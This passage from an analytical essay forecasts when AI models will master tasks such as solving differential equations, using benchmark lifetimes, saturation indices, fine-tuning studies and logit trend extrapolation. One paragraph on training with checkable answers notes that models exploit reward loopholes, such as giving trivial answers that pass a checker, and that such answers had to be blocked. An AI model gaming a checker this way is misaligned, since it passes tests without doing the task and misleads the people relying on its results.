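| 39 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16.7% |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The first row starts with eight benchmarks because ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index are only 8 and 13 months old. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the five benchmarks counted at 22 months and is no longer counted by 24. The estimated median lifetime is 22 months, the age at which the surviving share falls to half.

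The correction is modest in this small set. Using only the seven finished cases would put survival past 22 months at 3/7, or 43%, instead of 50%. The two youngest benchmarks don't affect the estimate, because both are younger than any finished benchmark was when it ended. The uncertain date for ARC-AGI-2 matters little. If a model actually passed 90% in March 2026, when the benchmark was 12 months old, survival past 22 months would be 51%. The estimate ends at zero because the longest-lived case in the set has finished. A larger set would probably include benchmarks that lasted longer, so the zero shouldn't be taken literally.

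Ten cases can't support a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the standard one for the error of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the 50% a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from roughly 15% to 85%. That range is too narrow, because the formula treats the cases as independent. Four of the seven endings fell within the year to November 2026, when a handful of companies' models were improving at everything together, so they partly reflect one wave of progress and are not four fully separate pieces of evidence.

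The method also assumes that all benchmarks still unfinished at a given age have the same prospects, whatever their scores. But Humanity's Last Exam, at 65%, probably has less time left than a benchmark of the same age stuck at 10%.

### How waiting changes the forecast

Each month that a benchmark survives also changes the forecast, as in the earlier invented example, where the chance fell from 50% to 38%. In general, if T is the lifetime and F(t) is the probability that it ends by age t, the chance that a benchmark which has survived to age a will end within a further time h is:

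P(T ≤ a + h, given T > a) = [F(a + h) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

The top is the forecast's original probability for the coming period (30% in that example), and the bottom is the probability still left (80%).

This method is easier to apply with a smooth curve than with ten data points. Lifetimes can't be negative and a few are very long, so a common choice is the *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. It is defined by a median and a spread, called sigma. With a median of two years and a sigma of 0.8, about two-thirds of lifetimes fall between 11 months and four and a half years. These round numbers are illustrative, but the median is close to the 22 months above.

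A new benchmark's chance of ending within one year is F(1), or 19%. If it survives two years, its chance of ending in the following year is about twice as high. F(2) is 50% and F(3) is 69.4%, so that chance is (69.4 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 39%. The median remaining wait at two years is about 17 months.

With the same curve, the chance of the event happening within the next year falls as the wait grows, to 33% after five years and 25% after ten, because a benchmark that has lasted that long is probably one of the hard ones. A forecaster who thought a benchmark's age was uninformative would use a constant monthly chance, which with a two-year median gives 29% for the next year at any age. There is too little data on benchmarks to choose between these curves, and the choice matters most for tasks that have gone unsolved for many years.

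For example, Humanity's Last Exam is 22 months old, and the log-normal curve gives it a 39% chance of reaching 90% within a year. The Kaplan–Meier figures give 33%, since survival falls from 50% to 33.3% by month 24 and stays there until month 39, but that estimate rests on three benchmarks. Neither estimate uses the current score, which seems a serious drawback because the score directly measures how far the models have to go. A strict believer in base rates would accept this drawback to avoid being misled by details.

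### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues offers a much larger comparison set, but saturation in their sense can happen at any score, even one far below 90%. Their *saturation index* compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the amount of noise to expect:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Index = exp(−R²)

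Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of questions. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

On a benchmark of 100 questions, the best model might score 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The square root of 100 is 10, so SE is √(0.0475/10 + 0.0651/10), or 0.106. R is 0.02/0.106, or 0.19. The index is exp(−0.19²), or about 0.97, which is near the top of the scale.

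An ordinary calculation of sampling error would divide by n rather than by its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size. On 100 questions the choice makes little difference, since dividing by n gives an index of 0.70, which is still just saturated. On 10,000 questions, the same two-point gap would be six ordinary standard errors wide, too wide to attribute to chance, yet dividing by the square root would still give an index of 0.70. When Akhtar and colleagues tried dividing by n, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60, 14 of them in the top band, therefore depends on a judgement about how much noise to allow for.

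Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. That trend was not statistically significant, although age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as one example of a benchmark that had resisted saturation, but scores on its second version have since passed 90%.

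Reading these shares as lifetimes probably understates how often benchmarks saturate after their first two years. If 43% of benchmarks ended within two years and 55% within five or more, the formula for waiting would give a benchmark that survived its first two years only a (54.5 − 42.9)/(100 − 42.9), or 20%, chance of saturating over the next three years or more. But in the table of ten, every benchmark whose outcome is known beyond two years had finished by 42 months.

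The shares can't be read that way because Akhtar and colleagues looked at each benchmark only once. If an eight-year-old benchmark is saturated, we know only that it saturated at some age up to eight, and it may have taken just six months. If it is unsaturated, its current age is only a minimum for the time to saturation, as with any censored case. The sample also favors old benchmarks that stayed in use. Most qualified by appearing in at least five developers' reports between 2022 and 2025, and every one needed a reasonably current leaderboard. A 2018 test that models had exhausted by 2020 would probably have fallen out of use and been left out of the sample, which makes old benchmarks look more durable than they were.

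Saturation in this sense can also reverse. *LiveBench*, a regularly refreshed test, had an index of 0.99 because its top five scores lay within 1.1 points of each other, even though they were only around 79%. A 500-question version of MATH had a lower index, 0.92, although its top five models had nearly finished it, with scores between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench pattern *stagnation*, and their conference slides give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a test where scores levelled off and later rose. GPQA Diamond seems to be another. The top five scores they list for it run from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.8 by their formula, and the best score has since risen by nearly eight points.

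So scores may bunch near 80% because models have reached a limit, because several companies have reached the same stage at the same time, or because errors in the answer key stop any model from scoring higher. Such errors are common enough to matter. Digital Applied reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 in the benchmark's second version, and that scores rose across the board. Models may have appeared stuck on some benchmarks for months when they were giving correct answers that the key marked wrong.

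### Months or years

The host of the Epoch AI podcast said that most benchmarks saturate within months and that really good ones may last a year or two. Stanford HAI writes that tests meant to stay hard for years were "saturated in months", but a few pages later in the same report it writes that harder tests remain useful for "only a few years". These remarks are hard to reconcile with a sample in which nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old still separate the leading models.

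Much of the conflict disappears if we consider only the young benchmarks. Suppose that those under 24 months old are spread evenly by age, that each has the same chance of saturating in any month, and that none becomes unsaturated again. For 42.9% of them to be saturated at a single moment, half must saturate within about 13 months of release, which is only a little slower than the podcast's impression. But the same monthly chance would leave just 4% unsaturated after five years, while 45.5% of the old group are unsaturated, so one process with a constant rate can't account for both age groups. Either the old benchmarks in the sample are unusually durable survivors, or they date from a period when benchmarks saturated more slowly, or some of them have become unsaturated again as one company pulled ahead.

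The end points differ too. People who talk about saturation on a podcast usually mean that scores have become too high to be interesting, and they tend to think of recent benchmarks that reached that point very quickly. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, answered the host with the example of GPQA, which he said was only really saturated two years after its release. That matches the 24 months in the table. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also describes GPQA as having "remarkable staying power".

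"Months" is too short a typical time for reaching a 90% threshold. None of the ten benchmarks is confirmed to have crossed it on its standard set-up in under a year. A range of 17 to 24 months, which covers five of the seven finished cases, is better supported, with a tail beyond three years.

### Which benchmarks belong in the comparison

Critics can fairly question how the ten benchmarks were chosen. All ten are famous, and a benchmark becomes famous by being useful to developers for a while. The table therefore omits benchmarks that models solved within a week of release and benchmarks that nobody attempted. These two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

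*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how many benchmarks narrower histories leave out. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, with results up to the middle of 2021. Only about half had results from three or more different dates. Among datasets introduced in 2018, the most popular fifth or so appeared in as many papers as all the others together. In a comparison of 20 popular datasets with 20 neglected ones, 35% of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, while none of the neglected ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones.

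Tests of differential equations look more like the neglected group. Slow progress on a neglected test may reflect a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability, as Ott and colleagues point out for benchmarks whose records stop improving. But general models can improve at a task that nobody is working on. A company that trains its model on mathematics as a whole will probably make it better at differential equations without ever measuring the improvement. Models could then have the ability long before anyone publishes a score that shows it, and a comparison set of published scores would give the later date.

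Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump. They concluded that progress on individual tasks is hard to predict, which fits the base-rate view. In more than a fifth of the curves, a forecaster who extrapolated from the flat stretch would have missed the jump. But these curves can't be used to estimate typical lifetimes. Ott and colleagues required at least five record results spread over at least a year, which excludes any benchmark that models finished in a few months. Their database also held only about a third of the record-setting results in the literature.

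Another problem in choosing comparable benchmarks is that starting scores don't consistently predict how long a benchmark lasts. GSM8K began at about 55% and lasted 17 months, while MATH began at 6.9% and lasted 42. But the newer FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 started at 3% or less and finished within 22 and 20 months, about as fast as SWE-bench Verified from 33% and faster than GPQA Diamond from 39%.

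This is partly because raw percentages are a poor measure of how far models are from mastering a test. Ott and colleagues note that the true floor of a test is the score of a trivial method, not zero. GPQA's questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and its starting score of 38.8% was only 18% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Even with that adjustment, GPQA took longer than two tests that started near zero. Using only tests with similar starting scores would leave fewer comparisons without clearly improving the forecast.

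For differential equations, the hardest choice is the starting date. Benchmarks are usually released when current models do badly on them, but a subject in the university syllabus has no release date. The count could start with the specialist network's test set of December 2019, when no general model could attempt it, or with the undergraduate benchmark published in early 2025. These dates are about five years apart, far more than the difference between a typical lifetime of 13 months and one of 24. The later date seems more comparable with the ten cases, which also start when general models were already making serious attempts. But choosing it still depends on knowing something about the task, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

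### Whether lifetimes are shrinking

Past lifetimes are a good guide only if benchmarks now last about as long as they used to. In the table, the three benchmarks from 2020 and 2021 lasted 17, 39 and 42 months. The four finished benchmarks released since late 2023 lasted 20 to 24 months.

That comparison exaggerates the change. A benchmark released in August 2024 couldn't have shown a lifetime of 39 months by the end of 2026, so any recent case that has finished must have finished fairly fast. The Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for this by including unfinished cases. It still gives a median lifetime of 22 months for the seven benchmarks released since November 2023, against 39 for the three older ones. With so few cases, this is suggestive at best. GSM8K also counts against the theory, because it is one of the older benchmarks and had the shortest lifetime of all ten.

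The rate at which models improve is better evidence. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. If a benchmark requires a fixed amount of progress that would have taken 42 months at the old rate, it would take 22 months at the new one. Epoch AI also cites a 40% acceleration in a measure of how long a task models can complete, which would shorten the 42 months to 30. In either case, a forecaster who doesn't adjust the lifetimes of MMLU and MATH will probably expect too long a wait.

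But benchmark designers have also been making their tests harder. Burnham says that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models scored zero, and that designers now have to be cleverer. The lifetimes in the table therefore depend on both how quickly models improve and how hard the tests are, so they could stay at around two years even while models improve faster.

The methods for solving differential equations taught in a first course have changed little in decades, and nobody revises them because a new model can do them. If the acceleration is real, models should master a fixed task of this kind sooner than a new benchmark on which they started with the same score. The harder classes, such as the search for conserved quantities, are more like modern benchmarks, because researchers can keep choosing systems that current models fail to solve.

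## The case for forecasting from tuned results

Benchmark lifetimes ignore something that forecasters have known about differential equations since 2019: a specialist neural network can learn to solve a large share of them. Forecasters who start from tuned results give this fact the most weight. They think the great uncertainty about any hard task is whether a neural network can learn it at all. A tuned success removes that uncertainty, and general models then follow as their developers add data, computing power and practice. The forecast becomes a sum:

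date of standard baseline = first tuned success + lag to a leading general model + lag to cheap models

This approach can distinguish between tasks that look the same in a table of lifetimes. Suppose current models score 2% on two new benchmarks, and training on a few hundred examples raises a model's score to 60% on one but leaves it at 2% on the other. Most people would expect general models to master the first benchmark sooner, even though the starting scores were the same.

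### How a tuned ability spreads

General models can pick up such an ability through their training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists ways this happens. The developers of Qwen and Olmo mixed instructions and answers into the text their models first learned from. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixtures produced. The test questions themselves stay out of the training data, so none of this is cheating.

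A model can also stop needing special training because it has improved at every step the task requires. To solve y' = xy, for example, you divide by y, integrate both sides and rearrange to get y = c exp(x²/2). A model that can do each step reliably only has to know the method, which is in standard textbooks.

Finally, developers can let a model practise, by reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as differential equations.

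These routes lead to different forecasts because developers add data and practice resembling a task when they want a better score on it, while general improvement also improves performance on tasks that nobody is thinking about.

### Predicting large models from small tuned ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They studied tasks on which small language models do no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly begin to improve. They wanted to predict from the small models alone where the improvement would begin.

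They measured a model's general strength by its *pretraining loss*, the average error in its predictions of the next token of ordinary text. A lower loss means a stronger model. The score on a task then stays flat until the loss falls to some threshold, and rises in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the threshold. Fine-tuning on the task raised E, which means that weaker models began to score, and more training examples raised it further. The formula that fitted best was

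E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C come from the data. To forecast for an untuned model, Snell and colleagues set D to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

In an invented case with k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.80, a model tuned on 5,000 examples would start to score once its loss fell below 2.23. The threshold would be 2.11 with 500 tuning examples and 1.88 with five examples in the prompt. A forecaster who knew only the first two thresholds could work out the third, then ask when developers would train a model with a loss that low.

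Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, saved at different points in training. They checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then discarded the strongest of the small versions to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, it still worked when reaching the threshold took up to 4.3 times the computing power used to train the remaining versions. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only about 2 on the other two tasks, which tested common sense and grammar. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, they would have six months to a year of warning.

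The warning also covers only the first sign of ability, and high scores can come long after that. When MMLU came out, the leading model already scored well above guessing, but the first score of 90% came 39 months later. Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a harder task, a set of programming problems on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Testing this would require a larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data.

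The method also helps to judge how informative a tuned result is. The most useful results for the fit came from small training sets, often of a few hundred examples, because these are closest to the untuned case. At the other extreme, Lample and Charton's network was trained on 40 million examples and had no general training. Its success showed that a transformer could learn to solve differential equations, but was little help in estimating when a general model would.

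### What happened when every model got the same tuning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much of the progress in general models came from training on tasks like the test. They compared 56 base models (models before any chat training), grouped by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. The newer models did much better for the same computing power. They then fine-tuned all 56 on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again.

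| Lead of newer models at equal computing power | As released | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

ARC Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In their original format, the tester doesn't list the options but checks which answer a model gives the highest probability. The newer models had almost no lead in this format, but a lead appeared when the researchers listed the options in the style of MMLU. So the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests. The researchers recreated the gap by tuning only the older models, at 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

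This is good evidence that tuned abilities spread to general models, since the newer models behaved like older ones that somebody had tuned. The evidence is weaker for tasks that nobody measures. MMLU and GSM8K were perhaps the two most influential benchmarks of their time, so developers had strong reason to prepare for them. Differential equations have never had that kind of attention. But the training material didn't have to match the test closely. The 100,000 questions came from other multiple-choice tests, and training on them also closed the gap on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Heavy training on calculus and algebra might similarly help with differential equations, though nobody seems to have measured it.

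Both studies are dated because they used small base models that had not learned to reason at length. Wang and Heckel (2026) tested the same idea on reasoning models in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They prepared each model with one solved example, followed by practice on the test questions. The target was the model's own majority answer, so it never saw the answer key. Before this preparation, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 points on a set of mathematics benchmarks. The lead almost vanished after every model was prepared in the same way.

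Models that practised on half of the test questions did about as well on the other half. Most likely, much of the tuning made the models familiar with the task and taught them little new mathematics. If so, when a tuned model succeeds, the general model may already have most of the ability it needs. One group of models, trained on the worked answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, did keep its lead. That kind of training, called *distillation*, seems to pass on real ability.

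### Practice on checkable answers

In the most common form of this training, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and a program marks each of them right or wrong. Training then makes an answer more likely if it did better than the group's average and less likely if it did worse:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so it can't learn a task through practice if it never gets a right answer.

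*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) got round this by having the model write easier versions of each problem, then easier versions of those. The researchers collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, could not. Ten of these were the starting points for about 5,000 variants, and the other 100 were the test. A program marked each answer by comparing it with a numerical calculation at five random places.

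After practice on the variants, the small model's single-attempt score rose from 1% to 82%. When it practised only on the ten original problems, its score never exceeded 3% and soon fell to zero. The 1% understates the model's initial ability, because Simonds and Yoshiyama had picked problems it failed. But the same model, trained with the same method, succeeded only when it had easier problems to practise on, so a failed attempt at tuning is weak evidence that a task is out of reach.

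The variants didn't even need to be well ordered. The paper illustrates them with this chain of functions to integrate, from hardest to easiest:

(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x²

The first denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the first function is the same as the third, and the second is harder than either. The training still worked because problems that the model always fails don't change the model.

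Simonds and Yoshiyama also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest with 20 hard integrals. Training raised its score from 50% to 73%. Extra practice on variants of each problem it still got wrong raised the score to 90%. However, Simonds and Yoshiyama counted a problem as solved if a right answer appeared at any point during that practice, so the 90% is closer to a best-of-k score. OpenAI's o1, a general model, got 80% with no special preparation and no checker.

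In both experiments, a general model did better than the tuned one. GPT-4o could already solve all the integrals in the first test, and o1 beat the tuned model's single-attempt score in the second. LADDER is therefore better evidence about cheap models than about leading ones. It shows that a very small model can learn most of this skill, and that a developer could add it at little cost.

The same method should work for differential equations, though checking the answers takes a little more care. If a model answers xy' − y + x = 0 with y = x log(cx), substitution leaves 2x instead of zero, and the answer gets no credit. But y = 0 trivially satisfies y'' − y = 0, and a model in training will find such loopholes. Simonds and Yoshiyama had to block answers that merely repeated the integral sign. For differential equations, the program could set random starting values. If y = 2 and y' = 0 at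 x = 0, the only right answer is y = eˣ + e⁻ˣ, and y = 0 fails. A company could add differential equations to its training in a short project, because the checker is simple and anyone can generate problems by working backwards from their solutions. Whether any company has done so is not public.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzles in the table of lifetimes, gives a current example of a gap between adapted and ordinary performance. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

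ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the previous version, explains the difference. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the system compresses the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, depending on how much effort the testers allowed, and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in GPT-5.6, without retraining.

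By the definitions used here, the adapted score is a tuned result, because the model had special equipment. The model passed 90% with this equipment by September, and no model had done so in the standard set-up by late November, so the lag is censored at more than two months. This tuning is unusual, though, because nobody trained the model on puzzles and the two settings are useful for any long task. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it treats every company's models alike, which is a good reason for a benchmark, but someone who uses the model with those settings on already has the higher ability. Testers could close a gap like this immediately by changing their rules, without the new model that a gap in knowledge would require.

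### From leading models to cheap ones

The lag between leading and cheap models is easier to measure, because testers run leading and open models on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI collects its estimates of this lag in *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from a British government institute. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis posted on an online forum, covers 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it takes a series of scores, usually five points apart, and measures how much later the first open model reached each score than the first closed model did.

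| What the estimate covers | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
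| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

These lags are for the best open models, most of which are far too large for an ordinary computer. For models that fit on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag is a year or less. Epoch's index also provides a rough check on cheap commercial models. GPT-5.4 nano, a very cheap OpenAI model from March 2026, scores 146.2, about a point below OpenAI's o3, which came out eleven months earlier, though the margins of error on both scores are several points wide. These figures suggest a lag of four months to a year between first general success and the standard baseline, with the upper half of that range more likely for a small model.

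The true wait could be longer. Each estimate measures how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already reached, so it covers only gaps that have since closed. If the gap is growing, the next one will take longer to close. The forum analysis finds that it has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Distillation shortens the wait, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers as soon as the large one is good enough.

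### When tuned success comes late, or doesn't spread

The lag from a tuned model to a leading general model is the weak point of the calculation, because it varies so much between known cases. For first-order equations it was several years. The specialist network passed 90% in 2019 when allowed 50 answers per problem, and general models could hardly attempt such problems before 2023. General models trailed the specialist networks of 2019 by years on integrals too, but they were ahead of the small models tuned for LADDER in 2025. General models also beat the specialists on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the best entry in the December 2026 competition results, a system built for the contest, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A general model had already scored 95.8% in November. The comparison isn't exact, because the competition uses different questions and its entries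 have to run offline, but the tuned system clearly wasn't years ahead of the general model.

Tuned systems probably no longer succeed before general ones, because tuned systems have changed. In 2019 only a specialist network could do the task. Today's specialists are mostly small models that researchers have adapted on a modest budget, and they compete with general models that cost vastly more to train. A small model's tuned success in 2026 may therefore come after the general success it is supposed to predict. Forecasters can still learn from it, but mainly about how soon cheap models will catch up.

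Cases where a tuned ability never spread are hard to find, partly because nobody goes back to test general models on an obscure task. Wang and Heckel's medical example comes close. The task was to diagnose patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans, in a format that is rare in training. Untuned models did badly, but after the preparation described above they did about as well as doctors. The models had the ability, but it didn't show in ordinary use, and better general models might not have shown it either without training on something similar. By the definition of a standard baseline, models have not mastered such a task, even if the remaining training is easy.

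Comparing public and private benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much worse models do on a task when developers have no reason to train for it. Open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The forum analysis suggests that developers of open models train towards the public tests or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Part of the difference may instead arise because testers run open models on private benchmarks through outside companies, whose versions sometimes work less well, and because OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one private benchmark, FrontierMath.

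Textbook differential equations are probably closer to the public case, even without a famous benchmark of their own, because developers train models heavily on mathematics and the methods overlap with calculus. The search for conserved quantities is a better test of whether abilities spread to tasks that developers don't target, because no company has an obvious reason to train for it. On the hard problems, an untuned DeepSeek model with one answer per problem still did better than the specialist model that Zhong and colleagues built, which had five, but it was less than halfway to 90%.

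## The case for extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters who extrapolate trends give the most weight to how fast models' scores on a test are rising, because this is the most direct evidence about when models will pass 90% on it. How long other benchmarks lasted is less direct evidence, since their tasks may have little in common with differential equations, and a specialist network's success doesn't show how long general models will take to match it. Two scores on the task itself, a year apart, show how far models have to go and how fast they are improving. If nobody has measured the task twice, these forecasters use a general index of ability instead, which has a longer and fairly steady record.

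### Straightening the curve

Scores can't keep rising in a straight line, because they stop at 100%. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve instead, and a simple model explains why. Suppose that a model's chance p of solving a problem depends only on the gap between its ability and the problem's difficulty:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of −4 gives a 2% chance, a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. If ability grows steadily, the score therefore rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Solving the formula for the gap gives

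log(p/(1 − p)) = gap

The left side is called the *logit* of p. It rises in a straight line whenever ability does, so a forecaster can convert scores to logits, extend the line and convert the result back to scores.

For example, suppose that scores rise from 20% to 50% in a year. The logit of 20% is log(0.25), or −1.39, and the logit of 50% is 0, so the logit rises by 1.39 a year. The logit of 90% is log(9), or 2.20. At the same rate, scores would reach 90% in another 2.20/1.39 = 1.58 years, or 19 months. A straight line through the raw percentages would reach 90% in 16 months and be above 100% five months later.

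The same calculation works for Humanity's Last Exam, where the benchmark lifetimes gave a 33% or 39% chance of a 90% score within a year. Models scored under 10% when the exam came out and 60.9% without tools 22 months later. If the logit of the score keeps rising at that pace, they will reach 90% within another 15 months. The chance of reaching it within a year is then perhaps a little under half, which is closer to the estimates from benchmark lifetimes than supporters of either method might expect.

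The date is sensitive to the rate, and also to mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores only 95%. With a ceiling of c, the forecaster should use log(p/(c − p)) instead of the ordinary logit. For the invented test, the results are:

| Assumption | Months from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|
| The rate holds and the key is right | 19 |
| The rate halves | 38 |
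| The rate doubles | 10 |
| 5% of the key is wrong | 23 |
| 8% of the key is wrong | 30 |
| 10% or more of the key is wrong | never |

If 5% of the answer key were wrong, models would solve 90% of the correctly marked problems after about 18 months, more than five months before the recorded score reached 90%. Scores on multiple-choice tests also need the correction for guessing described earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes both corrections to one set of scores by measuring how far each score has moved from the guessing rate toward the ceiling.

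Sampling error matters at least as much. If the invented test has 100 questions, the standard errors are 4 points on the first score and 5 on the second. The wait from the second test would be 30 months if the true values were 24% and 45%, but 13 months if they were 16% and 55%. Adding test dates or questions narrows this range.

The straight line also assumes that the problems are similar. If a fifth of them require a method that models haven't learned, the score will level off near 80% until models learn it, even if it rose smoothly before. o1-mini's all-or-nothing results on the undergraduate problems of late 2024 were some evidence of this.

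### Many benchmarks on one scale

Single benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. It uses *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The basic formula is the one above, with a slope a for each benchmark:

logit of the score = a × (C − D)

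C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates them all together from models that have taken several of the same tests. Suppose a model gets 50% on an old test and 12% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 0.2. The logits are 0 and −2, so the new test is 10 points harder. A later model that takes only the new test and gets 50% must then be 10 points more capable than the first.

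The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero point, so its scores, such as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, are meaningful only when compared with each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no dates. This regularity makes the index more useful for forecasting than it would be if scores moved erratically.

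In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without reasoning, the pace was 6 points a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, going from 50% to 90% requires a gain of 2.20/0.2, or 11 points, which is about nine months of progress at the faster pace and 22 months at the slower one.

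Real scores give an idea of the error. Epoch AI's data on single benchmarks include FrontierMath scores for two small OpenAI models of August 2025. One, with an index score of 138.8, got 8%, and the other, at 142.0, got 19%. Extending the line between them predicts a score of 90% at an index score of about 153.5, which the leading models passed around the end of 2025. But a model at 162.5 still scored 87% to 88% in June 2026, and the first known score above 90% came by September, so the forecast would have been roughly six to nine months too early. A careful forecaster could have done better, because two models so close together are a poor basis for a slope, and the faulty answers that Epoch AI later corrected would have held scores down. Even so, an error of that size is a large fraction of a typical benchmark's lifetime.

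A single general score also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on an index built from mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one for software engineering, according to a September summary on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. At 14 points a year, that six-point gap equals about five months of progress. The mathematics index seems the better guide to differential equations.

### Breaks in the trend

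Extrapolating a trend works only while the trend continues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and at 6 points a year, models would have needed until late 2027 to improve on its score by 20 points. GPT-5 did so in under 14 months.

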